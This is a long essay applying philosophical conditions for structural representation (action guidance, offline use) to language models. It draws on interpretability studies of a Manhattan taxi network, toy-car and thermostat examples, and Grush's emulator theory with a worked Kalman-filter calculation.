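# Action guidance and offline use as conditions on structural representation in language models

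## The four conditions and how a language model works

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. When asked for the way from a railway station to a museum, it will often give a route that works. Training may have left something like a map inside the network, a pattern of numbers whose parts relate to one another roughly as the streets do. If researchers found such a pattern, it would be one cause of the model's output. But the electricity supply is also a cause, and nobody thinks it represents the city, so the pattern would have to do something more to count as a representation.

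Researchers have already studied a simpler version of this case. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, using only records of each ride's origin, destination and turns. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the networks' picture of the city was incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate pattern for nearly every intersection. The map itself was good, and the illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's position. The outputs alone had not shown what was inside the network, and finding the patterns did not show whether the network used them as a map.

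### Ramsey's worry and the street map

Philosophers of cognitive science faced this problem before language models existed. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey argued that scientists of the mind often use "representation" for any structure that causally links a stimulus to a response. Cells in a frog's visual system, for example, respond to a passing bug and trigger a snap of the tongue. For Ramsey, this makes them a link in a causal chain, like the firing pin in a gun, but it isn't enough to make them representations. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, quotes Ramsey's comparison with a theorist who calls an organ a pump but then explains that it only absorbs a chemical, which would make it a sponge. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to show that a structure really does the job of standing in for something else. Paweł Gładziejewski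 (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, meets the challenge by starting from the street map, which everyone agrees is a representation. He lists what a map does for its user, then asks whether an internal structure does the same things for the system that contains it.

Two terms make the list easier to state. The *vehicle* is the structure that does the representing, such as the ink on the paper or a pattern of numbers in a network. The *object* is whatever the vehicle stands for. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015), Gładziejewski names four conditions:

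1. Structural resemblance: relations among the parts of the vehicle mirror relations among the parts of the object, and the system's success depends on their doing so.
2. Action guidance: the vehicle's function is to steer what the system does with respect to the object, by way of some other component (the *consumer*) that uses it.
3. Decouplability: the vehicle can do this steering without a causal connection to the object, in a weaker or a stronger sense.
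4. Error detection: the system can find out that the vehicle is wrong, as a walker does on meeting a wall where the map shows a street.

Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as sufficient for representation, not as a definition. A structure that meets all four is enough like a map to count as a representation. If it misses one, there is less reason to call it a representation, but it might still represent something on other grounds. Language models are hardest to judge on the second and third conditions, action guidance and offline use. It is unclear whether producing text is action at all, and a network that has only processed text was never in direct contact with the streets in the first place.

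### Structural resemblance, and why it is too cheap

Gładziejewski takes the definition of resemblance from a 2004 paper by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Let the vehicle be a system (V, R_V), where V is a set of things and R_V a set of relations among them, and let the object be a system (O, R_O) of the same kind. The vehicle structurally resembles the object if, for at least some of the things in V and some of the relations in R_V, there are one-to-one mappings *f* from V to O and *g* from R_V to R_O such that:

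whenever r(v₁, …, vₙ) holds in the vehicle, g(r)(f(v₁), …, f(vₙ)) holds in the object.

A map shows three points in a row, *a*, *b* and *c*, with 2 cm from *a* to *b* and 3 cm from *b* to *c*. Three buildings, A, B and C, stand in that order on a straight street, with 200 metres from A to B and 300 from B to C. Here *f* sends each point to the building with the same letter, and *g* sends the relations "lies between" and "is nearer to … than to …" on the paper to their counterparts on the street. Since *b* lies between *a* and *c*, B should lie between A and C, and since *a* is nearer to *b* than to *c*, A should be nearer to B than to C. Both hold on the street, so a walker going from A to C can learn from the map that the route passes B. If the labels of *b* and *c* were swapped, the walker would wrongly infer that C lies between A and B.

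O'Brien and Opie's definition is weaker than full isomorphism, which would require every element on each side to have a partner. A map can leave out the lamp posts and still resemble the town. The vehicle also doesn't have to look like its object, because only the pattern of relations counts. Maps use colour to show height, and a network could use distances between lists of numbers to show distances between buildings. A network could also represent the town without anything like a flat layout. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary language models store relations mostly as links between pairs of items, and seldom as positions in one coordinate system. The models combine these links when a question requires it. A set of correct links such as "X is next to Y" can satisfy the definition as well as a drawing can.

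This tolerance makes resemblance very easy to find. The three points on the map also resemble three stations on a railway line, or three moments in an afternoon, because "between" has a counterpart in each. Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that anyone who is free to choose the mappings can find such a correspondence in almost any complicated system. A network with thousands of numbers at each step is complicated enough. So Gładziejewski adds that the resemblance has to be *exploited*, meaning that the system's success or failure must depend, and not by accident, on whether the resemblance holds. The map's resemblance to the railway stations fails this condition because the walker's success doesn't depend on it.

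Even a structural match that guides action isn't enough for representation, a point usually illustrated with a key. Tonneau imagines moving into a flat with a bunch of keys from the landlord and trying them one by one until the door opens. The right key opens the door because its structure matches the lock's, yet nobody would say that the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski accepts the example and takes it as the reason to require more. A key is useful only while it is in the lock, whereas a map of Tokyo is useful in an armchair in Europe. The third condition, offline use, captures this sort of difference. He also concedes that action guidance and offline use, without the other two conditions, would let in structures that represent nothing, so he requires all four together.

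Tonneau draws a more radical conclusion from the key. Tonneau argues that to use one thing as a representation of another, a user must know the second thing independently of the first. Since no internal structure of a brain ever has such a user, according to Tonneau, science should drop internal representations altogether. This position is consistent, but it rules out mental maps in animals and people as well as in language models, so it doesn't help determine whether language models differ from animals and people in this respect.

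### How a language model produces text

Applying the conditions to a language model requires knowing where a vehicle could be inside the model and what could use it. The model first divides its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of *layers*. Researchers look for vehicles in the model's *activations*, which are the numbers it computes at each layer and token position. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied has 48 layers, with 1,600 numbers at every position.

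Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying such networks, describe each layer as adding to a running total. If h is the list of numbers at all positions after one layer, the next layer computes

h_new = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h)),

leaving aside some rescaling. The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For the current position it computes a relevance weight for that position and for every earlier one, then adds in a weighted sum of information from all of them. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers at "easy" can come to reflect that the class, and not the student, was easy.

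In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a change to the activations at one position can affect that position and later ones, but not earlier ones. A model can pass information to later positions in two ways. It can write a token, which then becomes part of the input, or it can compute something at one position that later positions access through attention, without writing it out. Any planning that the model doesn't write out has to use the second way.

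After the top layer, the network turns the activations at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A program samples one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Within a single run, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a token added to the text.

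All of this depends on the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Developers set them by training. In the first and longest stage, the network predicts each next token in existing text, and its weights are adjusted to make the true continuation more probable. A model with only this training is a *text predictor*. Nobody gives it a map; if it acquires one, that is because a map helped it predict. To make an assistant, developers then train the model on sample conversations, and after that on people's rankings of alternative responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses, these are scored (for example, by a model of human preferences or an automatic check that a program runs), and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the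 first stage that predicting tokens is all a finished model does. They call this the "redescription fallacy" because it ignores the later stages and mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does.

Many recent models have also learned to write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the model can work through problems that take more successive steps than its layers could handle in one pass.

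### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main tools for finding out what activations do. One is a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict some property from the activations. The simplest probe computes ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations at one position and W and b are learned from labelled examples. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations contain information about it. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a probe of this kind to the taxi network's activation patterns for four fifths of the intersections and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 98.8% of the variation in both latitude and longitude, so the patterns look very much like a map of Manhattan.

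But it does not show that the network uses the coordinates, and Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that it does. The probe is not part of the network, so it shows what an outside observer can extract, not whether any later layer extracts the same thing. Barez and colleagues add that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the property. A complex enough probe can even compute the property from information the network never combines. To guard against that last possibility, researchers check how well the same probe learns random labels.

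Experiments support these worries. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 conclusion by Yanai Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy does not track how much a task depends on the property the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models that judge whether statements are true or false. Many of the features a probe relied on had little to do with the model's verdict, although some mattered to both. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images as well as text. Probes could read spatial information from both. Editing the activations along a single direction had a clear spatial effect in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither that edit nor a broader one had a specifically spatial effect.

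To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. They can remove information about a property by subtracting from h its component along the direction the probe found. For instance, removing information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural makes a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers can also replace activations with those from a run on a different input (*activation patching*), or add a chosen list of numbers to them to push the output one way (*steering*).

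Interventions can also mislead. Removing information may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere. If the removal wrecks the output, the edit may have damaged more than its target, so careful studies compare it with an edit of the same size in a random direction. Ramsey raises a further difficulty. A gun won't fire without its firing pin, but the pin doesn't represent anything, so showing that a part matters isn't enough to show that it works as a map.

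The experiment that Beckmann and colleagues call "teleportation" partly answers this difficulty. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but by different moves. They gave the network a ride that ended at the first intersection, then subtracted the pattern for that intersection from the activations and added the pattern for the second. If the patterns work as places on a map, the next move should be the one that reaches the destination from the second intersection. In 200 such cases, the network chose that move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and never without the edit. The edit produced the move that was right for the new position rather than just disturbing the output, which is what one would expect if the network's choice of turn depends on which pattern corresponds to which place.

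## What it takes for an internal structure to guide action

The taxi network's patterns for intersections affect which turn it chooses, but Gładziejewski's second condition requires more than an effect. A street map guides a walker because she reads it, and she arrives because what she reads is true of the streets. A brain or a network has no one inside to read its maps, so a theory of internal maps must explain which ordinary component uses the map as the walker does, and what counts as success for that component.

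### The consumer and the grooved car

Gładziejewski calls this component the consumer, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On his account, representation involves three parties: the vehicle, the object and the consumer. A component is a consumer if three things are true of it:

1. It has a job in the mechanism, and its success at the job depends on how things stand outside the mechanism.
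2. It has no causal contact with those outside things, but it does have causal contact with the vehicle.
3. It works properly only if the vehicle structurally resembles those outside things.

His illustration is a toy car that Ramsey took from the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car has to drive through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. The car contains a groove of the same shape, with a rudder sitting in it. As the car rolls forward, the rudder moves along the groove. Each bend turns the rudder, which turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels.

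The groove is the vehicle, the track is the object and the steering wheel is the consumer. The rudder only connects the groove to the steering wheel. The steering wheel's job is to point the front wheels along the track, but the groove, not the track, turns it through the rudder. It does its job only if the bends in the groove match the bends in the track.

Suppose there is also a C-shaped groove and a C-shaped track. That gives four combinations:

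| Groove | Track | How the car steers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | in an S | gets through |
| C | S | in a C | hits a wall |
| S | C | in an S | hits a wall |
| C | C | in a C | gets through |

The shape of the groove determines how the car steers, but whether the car gets through depends on whether the groove matches the track. Changing either the groove or the track can mean that they no longer match.

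Gładziejewski departs from Millikan on what makes a component a consumer. Millikan appeals to the component's evolutionary history, while Gładziejewski looks only at what it now contributes to the larger mechanism. For example, the heart's function is to pump, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping moves the blood. By this standard, any machine with the right organisation can contain a consumer, even a car built this morning.

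Grabarczyk, in *Między receptorem a interpretatorem*, a discussion of Gładziejewski's book on the subject, objects that a "consumer" is hard to tell apart from an "interpreter". If a consumer had to interpret the representational vehicle, the theory would reintroduce a little reader inside the system. The car example shows that a consumer doesn't have to interpret, since a steering wheel understands nothing. But the car's parts are clearly separate. In a system whose components all transform what they receive and pass it on, the boundary between vehicle and consumer may be much less clear.

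### Why guidance alone is not enough

The idea that representations exist to guide action is older than Gładziejewski's papers. Mark Bickhard based his account of representation on action, and complained that philosophers treated a representation as something the world stamps on the mind and neglected what the organism does with it. Any action succeeds under some conditions and fails under others. For example, swimming helps a bacterium when it is moving up a sugar gradient, and tumbling helps when it is moving down. An animal with several actions open to it has internal states that indicate which of them it could perform now, and each state presupposes that the conditions for success hold. For Bickhard, the state represents those conditions. He thought this explained how an animal can discover its own errors, because it can register that an action has failed even though it can't step outside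 itself to compare its internal states with the world.

Rosenberg and Anderson (2004), in *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, turn a similar thought into a definition. A token T represents an entity E for a subject S in circumstances C if and only if S standardly uses T, in C, to guide its actions with respect to E. In one of their examples, a computer about to print a document reads a string of characters from its disk and sends the document to the printer that the string picks out. They hold that the string represents the printer because of how the computer uses it. On their view, the string would still represent the printer if a random number generator had produced it and it was the right one only by luck.

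Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, accepts that representations guide action but denies that this is what makes them representations. He imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. All three are guided to their destination, but only the third is guided directly by a representation (the local may have a map in his head). The map user relies on a correspondence between the map and the city, while the person following the balls only has to get from each ball to the next.

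Gładziejewski also takes a counterexample from the research of Randall Beer, who used simulated evolution to produce an agent with a virtual eye and a small neural network. The agent moves sideways beneath falling shapes, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Beer analysed the network and found no model of the agent's surroundings, and no internal states that reliably went with circles or with diamonds. Yet activity in the network's middle layer precedes and helps cause each catch or escape, and each of these actions can fail. Gładziejewski argues that Bickhard's theory would therefore have to call this activity a representation. Bickhard could accept that result, but then "representation" would cover almost any internal state that leads to behaviour, which was Ramsey's original complaint.

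Anderson and Rosenberg count the frog's bug-detecting cells as representations because the link from fly to cell and the link from cell to tongue can each fail. Scraps of paper can set off the cells. And if surgeons remove the relevant brain area on one side, the nerve eventually grows into the other side, and the frog snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski finds neither case convincing. In his view, the scraps share with flies the properties that trigger the cells, such as being small and dark, and the rewired frog has a scrambled reflex, like a light switch wired to the wrong lamp.

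Anderson later conceded, in a paper with Anthony Chemero, that not everything that guides action is a representation. On Gładziejewski's two-factor theory, a representation must also correspond to its object and guide action by means of that correspondence. The red balls don't qualify because they guide action without corresponding to the city. Neither does a forgotten map in a drawer, since it guides no one even though it corresponds to the city.

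### When a system exploits a resemblance

The two factors also have to be connected, which is why Gładziejewski requires the resemblance to be exploited. Millikan's theory already required a mapping between a system of signs and the world, and Nicholas Shea's *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (2010) asked whether that mapping really helped to explain anything. His *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) sets a condition under which it would. A match in structure can help determine what something represents only if the system uses the match.

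Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, recounts one of Shea's examples of a structural resemblance that goes unused. Suppose vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. The calls then resemble the predators in structure, but the monkeys only learn how to respond to each call and never compare the calls' pitches. If the calls for the tallest and shortest predators had been swapped from the start, the monkeys would have escaped just as well. To exploit a resemblance, a system has to be sensitive to the relations among the parts of the vehicle, and those relations have to correspond to something in the object that matters to what the system does.

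The grooved car passes this test. Its rudder goes through the bends one after another, so rearranging them would send the car into a wall. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, contrast this case with a thermostat. A metal strip in the thermostat changes shape as the room warms, and its shape switches the furnace on or off. The strip's possible shapes resemble the possible temperatures, because the shape for 33°C is closer to the shape for 34°C than to the shape for 17°C. If the shape for 33°C were instead closer to the shape for 17°C, the thermostat would work just as well, provided that each shape still put the furnace in the right state, so the thermostat doesn't depend on the resemblance.

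The view behind this contrast is that exploiting a structural correspondence makes a mechanism representational in a way that a detector is not. Artiga (2026) calls this view "structuralism" and lists Ramsey and Shea among its defenders.

### Causing behaviour and causing success

A sceptic could reply that "guides action" just means "causes behaviour". The groove makes the steering wheel turn, just as the firing pin makes the gun go off. The match between groove and track doesn't push on anything, so it seems to be something an observer notices about the mechanism, not part of how it works.

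Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer with the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would also change Y. Here, X is the degree of similarity between the vehicle and its object, and Y is how well the system performs. Similarity is then a cause of success if raising or lowering similarity raises or lowers performance.

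They apply this to rats in a thought experiment that shows what evidence would count. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, tend to be active together in a pattern that mirrors the distances between places around the rat. If a rat exploits this resemblance to find food in a maze it has already learned, distorting the pattern should make it worse at finding the food, and greater distortion should make it worse still.

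Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the similarity between map and maze causes the rat's success, while the map's own structure affects which route it takes. They are answering the objection that the map's structure may be the real cause, since the only way to change the similarity is to change the map or the maze. Changing the map changes the rat's route, but if the experimenters also changed the maze to fit the new map, the rat would find the food by its new route as easily as before. Likewise, an S-shaped groove always makes the car steer in an S, but the car succeeds on one track and crashes on the other. We can predict the result from whether the groove matches the track, but not from the groove alone.

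Bielecka and Miłkowski make a related point in *Representationalism and Rationality*. Alice waits at a stop for the bus that usually comes at 9:05, not knowing that the service ended the day before. A few days earlier, the same behaviour would have got her to the university. Her wait fails because her picture of the bus service is out of date, and it would be hard to explain why a sensible person is sitting there without mentioning that picture. They don't extend this to all successful behaviour, though. They think a bacterium can follow a chemical gradient without representing anything.

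More similarity isn't always better. An internal map that included every detail would take too long to use, and a statistical model that fits its past data too closely predicts new data badly. So Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim only that similarity promotes success within a certain range.

The reply to the sceptic correctly separates the cause of an action from the cause of its success, and it suggests a test: change the vehicle, change the object, then change both together. But Facchin argues that mere detectors pass as well. Suppose a room goes through temperatures a, b and c in that order, while the thermostat's strip goes through the shapes for a, c and b. The furnace will then respond to the wrong temperature. The thermostat therefore depends on a resemblance, since the order of the strip's states has to match the order of the temperatures. Any detector has to match its object in this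 way. If exploiting a resemblance to guide action were enough for structural representation, thermostats would have structural representations too.

This resemblance amounts to little more than the strip being in the right state at the right time, but O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only that some relations match, so it can't exclude the thermostat. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second way to distinguish maps from detectors is by what controls the vehicle. Someone who knows a route by heart turns left at the church because the church is there, while someone using satellite navigation turns left because of what the device has computed, although the device must also follow her position. The thermostat's strip is like the first person because the temperature controls it, whereas the groove keeps its shape when the track changes. Even if this distinction holds, it concerns the vehicle's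 independence from its object, so the action-guidance condition can't separate maps from detectors without the condition on offline use.

### Three meanings of "action"

The examples of action so far have mostly been movements, such as driving, running and snapping at flies. But Gładziejewski doesn't limit the action-guidance condition to movement, and his papers don't always use "action" in the same sense. There are three ways to read the condition, and a system could meet it on one reading and fail it on another.

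On the broadest reading, a vehicle guides action if its resemblance to the object helps some internal consumer do its job better. That job could be steering, but Gładziejewski adds in a note that it could also be making a decision or categorizing things. In the same paper, he follows Bickhard in tying the consumer's success to keeping an organism far from thermodynamic equilibrium (roughly, alive and intact). Taken strictly, that would exclude the car in his own example. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept any scientifically respectable measure of how well a mechanism performs its function, which allows for nonliving machines.

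Gładziejewski uses a narrower, technical sense of action, taken from the predictive-coding theory of the brain, in which action is *active inference*. According to the theory, a brain uses an internal model of the causes of its sensory signals to predict which signals will arrive next. It can keep the mismatch between predicted and actual signals small by changing its hypothesis about their causes, or by acting so that the signals come to match the prediction, which is active inference.

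The theory connects this with survival. An organism expects to stay within a limited range of states, such as being fed and uninjured. A signal *s* that is improbable according to its model *m* has a high *surprisal*, −log P(*s* | *m*), and the organism acts to avoid such signals. If an animal sees a tiger and recognizes it, running away helps fulfill its expectation of safety. If it mistakes the tiger for a plush toy, it stays, and the expectation fails badly. To act well in this sense, the organism needs a model that mirrors how likely each cause is to produce particular sensations, how causes develop and affect one another, and how common each cause is. A wrong hypothesis may succeed once, but on average it leads to larger errors.

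Gładziejewski notes that active inference differs from what people ordinarily do when they act on a map. Ordinary action comes from someone's desires or intentions, whereas active inference is defined without them, which suits a theory that tries to explain the mechanism without assuming a person inside it. However, Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, examines a simple neural network that controls a robot and is capable of active inference, and argues that neither the network nor any part of it is a representational vehicle. If that is right, a system can perform active inference without containing anything that works as a map.

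The remaining reading comes from a looser remark in the predictive-coding paper. Gładziejewski says that maps also guide "cognitive actions", such as judging how far apart two places are or comparing routes without taking any of them. These actions succeed when the judgement is true or the chosen route is good. They require no bodily movement or change in sensory signals, so a system could perform them without active inference.

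How broad this reading is depends on what makes a mental process an action. Gładziejewski gives examples but no test, while Rosenberg and Anderson give a demanding one. For them, a cognitive process is an action only if it is under intentional control, meaning that attention, short-term memory, practised learning and the like can modify it, and if its results contribute to the circumstances that the subject uses to direct its movements. When a person works out the distance between two stations and then sets off for the nearer one, the calculation easily qualifies. The same calculation would not qualify in a system that had no movements to direct, even if the system's judgement was correct and depended on an accurate internal map.

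## What it takes for a structure to be usable offline

Gładziejewski's third condition is that a representation must be able to do its job when its object is out of reach, as a map can. The toy car's groove has this independence from its object, but the thermostat's strip does not. An object can be out of reach in several ways, and a structure can be cut off from its object in one way while still depending on it in another.

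### Weak and strong decouplability

Gładziejewski distinguishes two grades of independence by asking which parts of a system have a causal connection to the object:

- A representation is *weakly decouplable* if and only if it can perform its action-guiding function when there is no causal connection between the vehicle and the object, and none between the consumer and the object.
- A representation is *strongly decouplable* if and only if it can perform that function when there is no causal connection between the object and the whole system that contains the vehicle and the consumer.

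The grooved car is his example of the weak grade. The track doesn't affect the groove or the steering wheel. But the groove is useful only while the car is driving on the track, so the car as a whole is always in contact with the object.

For the strong grade, he imagines a car that carries a miniature car and a miniature S-shaped track. Before setting off, the large car generates several miniature grooves at random and sends the miniature car through the miniature track with each one. A C-shaped groove sends the miniature car into a wall and an S-shaped one gets it through, so the large car uses the S-shaped groove as the template for its own. While it is choosing, no part of the large car is in contact with the real track, which need not be nearby.

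The example assumes that the miniature track has the same shape as the real one. If the real track were C-shaped, the same tests would lead to the wrong groove, and the error would show up only when the car crashed. A system working offline can choose an action without contact with the object, but whether the action succeeds still depends on the object.

Both definitions concern what a representation *can* do, so a vehicle can still meet the condition when its object is present, just as a map of Tokyo is still a map when its owner is in Tokyo. If researchers find that a vehicle is in contact with its object during some task, they still have to ask whether it would work without that contact.

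### Satellite navigation and a map of Tokyo

In his paper on predictive coding, Gładziejewski draws a similar distinction between partial and complete *detachment*, which he illustrates with two uses of ordinary maps.

A driver following satellite navigation in a strange city is using a map in a partly detached way. Her decisions depend on what the map shows and not directly on the streets, and the map lets her prepare for turns she can't see yet. The detachment is only partial because she is driving through the city the whole time and corrects her decisions by what is in front of her. Detachment is complete when someone sits in a European flat with a map of Tokyo, learning how far apart the districts are or preparing for a trip that may never happen.

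Complete detachment and strong decouplability are nearly the same idea, because in both cases the user has no contact with the object while using the map. The examples differ in what the map is for. The car uses its miniature to prepare for driving, while the reader in the flat may only want to know a distance, in which case her map guides action only if reaching a judgement counts as action.

Partial detachment and weak decouplability differ more. The grooved car is more cut off from the track than the driver is from the streets, because its steering wheel has no contact with the track, whereas she sees the streets and her device tracks where she is. But the car is less able to anticipate what is ahead, because its rudder reaches each bend in the groove only when the car does, whereas her map shows the streets ahead. Partial detachment is also a matter of degree, since the driver can rely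 more or less heavily on the screen, while weak decouplability depends on whether certain causal links could be missing altogether.

According to predictive coding, the brain has an internal model called a generative model. Gładziejewski calls such models at least weakly decouplable, on the assumption that each prediction comes before the signal it predicts. This is a generous reading of his own definition, because sensory signals keep correcting the model and so connect it causally to its object, even if it is always a moment ahead. In the predictive-coding paper, he accordingly compares everyday perception and action to satellite navigation, and he treats complete detachment as an open question. He finds some support for the possibility in imagery, which activates brain areas that normally serve perception and movement, and in proposals that the dreaming brain runs its model without correction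 from the senses. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, disputes that these models are structural representations at all. If he is right, using them offline would not make them work as maps do.

### Dancing partners and absent things

The idea behind the condition is older than either paper. Gładziejewski takes it from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that a representation can function even when its object is not "reliably present and manifest". Gładziejewski also cites Andy Clark and Rick Grush, who developed the idea in an argument about whether minds need internal representations.

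Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, was answering theorists who doubted that the internal states guiding action stand for things in the world. They favoured cases like ballroom dancing, where each partner's movements continuously affect the other's and it seems artificial to say that a state in one dancer's head stands for the other dancer. Clark replied that in all such cases the object is present and drives the behaviour from moment to moment, whereas the main reason for positing internal representations had been to explain how people deal with what is distant, merely possible or nonexistent, as when they plan next year's holiday or count the windows of a house where they used to live.

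Clark distinguished two senses in which an inner state can stand in for something. In the weak sense, it carries information about the thing and helps control behaviour. For example, some cells in a rat's brain track which way its head is facing and help it run a maze. In the strong sense, the state must also be able to control behaviour appropriately when the thing is absent or doesn't exist. He thought this ability marks the clearest cases of representation.

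His weak sense of "stand-in" differs from Gładziejewski's weak decouplability, which requires that a vehicle be able to work without any causal connection to its object. The rat's cells can be stand-ins in the weak sense even if they never work without signals about the position of the head. Many detectors are weak stand-ins, but a plain detector that needs its object to activate it isn't weakly decouplable.

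Clark's opponents could answer that planning holidays is a small and late addition to intelligence, which mostly deals with what is in front of us. Clark accepted that dealing with the present came first, and found in reaching a mechanism that could connect it to planning. Signals about the arm's position take between 200 and 500 milliseconds to become usable, yet people make corrections that seem to rely on such signals within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach. Engineers face the same delay in chemical plants, where they sometimes add a circuit that predicts the feedback before it arrives. If the brain contains such a circuit, it could also run by itself while the arm is at rest.

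### Grush's emulator

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, calls this circuit an *emulator* and describes it with the mathematics of the Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to estimate the state of something from noisy measurements. The emulator keeps a running estimate of the state of the body. Whenever the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends the emulator a copy. The emulator then works in two steps. If the senses measure the state directly, they are:

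prediction = V × last estimate + command

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − prediction)

V describes how the state changes by itself, and K is the fraction of the sensory error that the emulator corrects. Grush's emulator handles many quantities at once, such as joint angles and muscle tensions, so V is a matrix. The simplest case has one quantity, here the distance of a hand from the body in centimetres. In this example, the hand stays where it is unless it receives a command, so V = 1, and K is 0.25.

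The emulator last estimated the hand's position at 10 cm, and the brain sends a command that should move the hand 5 cm outwards. The emulator predicts 15 cm, but the sensory measurement is 17 cm, an error of 2 cm. Since the senses are noisy, the emulator corrects only a quarter of the error, giving a new estimate of 15.5 cm. After a second command of the same size, it predicts 20.5 cm, the measurement is 20.1 cm, and the new estimate is 20.4 cm.

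Now the hand stops, and the person wonders how to reach a cup 32 cm away. To answer this offline, the brain must do two things. It sets K to zero, so that the senses no longer affect the estimate, and it stops the commands from reaching the muscles. It can then try out a plan of two 6 cm movements:

| | Last estimate | Command | Prediction | Senses report | K | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
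| Moving, step 1 | 10 | +5 | 15 | 17 | 0.25 | 15.5 |
| Moving, step 2 | 15.5 | +5 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 0.25 | 20.4 |
| Imagining, step 1 | 20.4 | +6 | 26.4 | 20.4 | 0 | 26.4 |
| Imagining, step 2 | 26.4 | +6 | 32.4 | 20.4 | 0 | 32.4 |

The imagined hand ends within half a centimetre of the cup, so the plan is good. Two 5 cm movements would have ended at 30.4 cm, which is too short. If K had stayed at 0.25, sensory feedback from the unmoved hand would have kept pulling the estimate back towards it, and the plan with two 5 cm movements would have seemed to end at about 27 cm. If the brain had let the commands through, it would have moved the hand instead of imagining the movement.

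Grush illustrates the same process with ship navigation. The crew uses the ship's last position, speed and rudder angle to work out on a chart where it should be, then adjusts the result by taking bearings on landmarks or stars. In thick fog the crew cannot take bearings, so K is effectively zero, but the ship is still moving through the water that the chart represents. This resembles weak decouplability. A crew that plots a crossing in another ocean while still in harbour is closer to strong decouplability.

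Gładziejewski thinks that emulators can be strongly decoupled, and imagining a reach is a possible example. But the arm is still attached while the person imagines moving it, and the brain still receives its signals but disregards them. Phantom limbs are a better case because the limb is gone. Grush notes that patients who can move a phantom arm at will usually lost the arm without a period of paralysis beforehand, whereas those whose arm was paralysed before the amputation often can't. He suggests that the emulator of a paralysed arm slowly learns that commands have no effect, and continues to predict this after the amputation. Without the paralysis, the emulator doesn't learn this and goes on predicting movement. If he is right, an emulator can keep working when its object no longer exists, although it then guides no actual reaching.

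Grush also explains why motor imagery requires more than activity in the brain's motor centres while the body is still. He compares the opposing view, which some researchers held, to a pilot moving her hands and feet with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator attached. Commands to muscles are not sensations of movement, so something has to work out what the commands would lead to. An offline process therefore counts as using a model only if it contains one. A system that runs through a sequence of outputs internally, with nothing to predict their consequences, is rehearsing those outputs without using a model.

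An emulator need not resemble the body part by part. Grush allows that it could be a large table of past commands and their results, in which the brain looks up the nearest match. He prefers what he calls an articulated emulator, in which, for example, one group of neurons corresponds to the angle of the elbow and another to the arm's inertia, and the groups affect each other as those quantities do. Both kinds could run offline and make the same predictions. So successful offline prediction doesn't show that the parts of the vehicle mirror the parts of the object, and researchers have to establish that separately.

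Place cells may form a structure that both mirrors an animal's surroundings and can be used offline. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes several models of how mammals plan routes, in which the animal uses its place-cell network offline, before moving, and relies on the network's match with the surroundings to find the shortest route to a goal. Recordings show that place cells fire when a rat is outside the places they normally respond to, especially when it is resting or at a point where it has to choose. Researchers still disagree about whether the rat's brain uses this activity to compare routes.

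### Plants, detectors and offline control

Some critics think that offline control is too common to be a mark of representation. Gładziejewski cites Anthony Chemero, and Francisco Calvo Garzón and Ángel García Rodríguez, in connection with this objection, which is one reason he insists on all four conditions. Some plants, for example, turn their leaves during the night towards where the sun will rise, guided by an internal daily rhythm. At midnight there is no sunlight for the plant to follow, but few people would conclude that it represents the sunrise.

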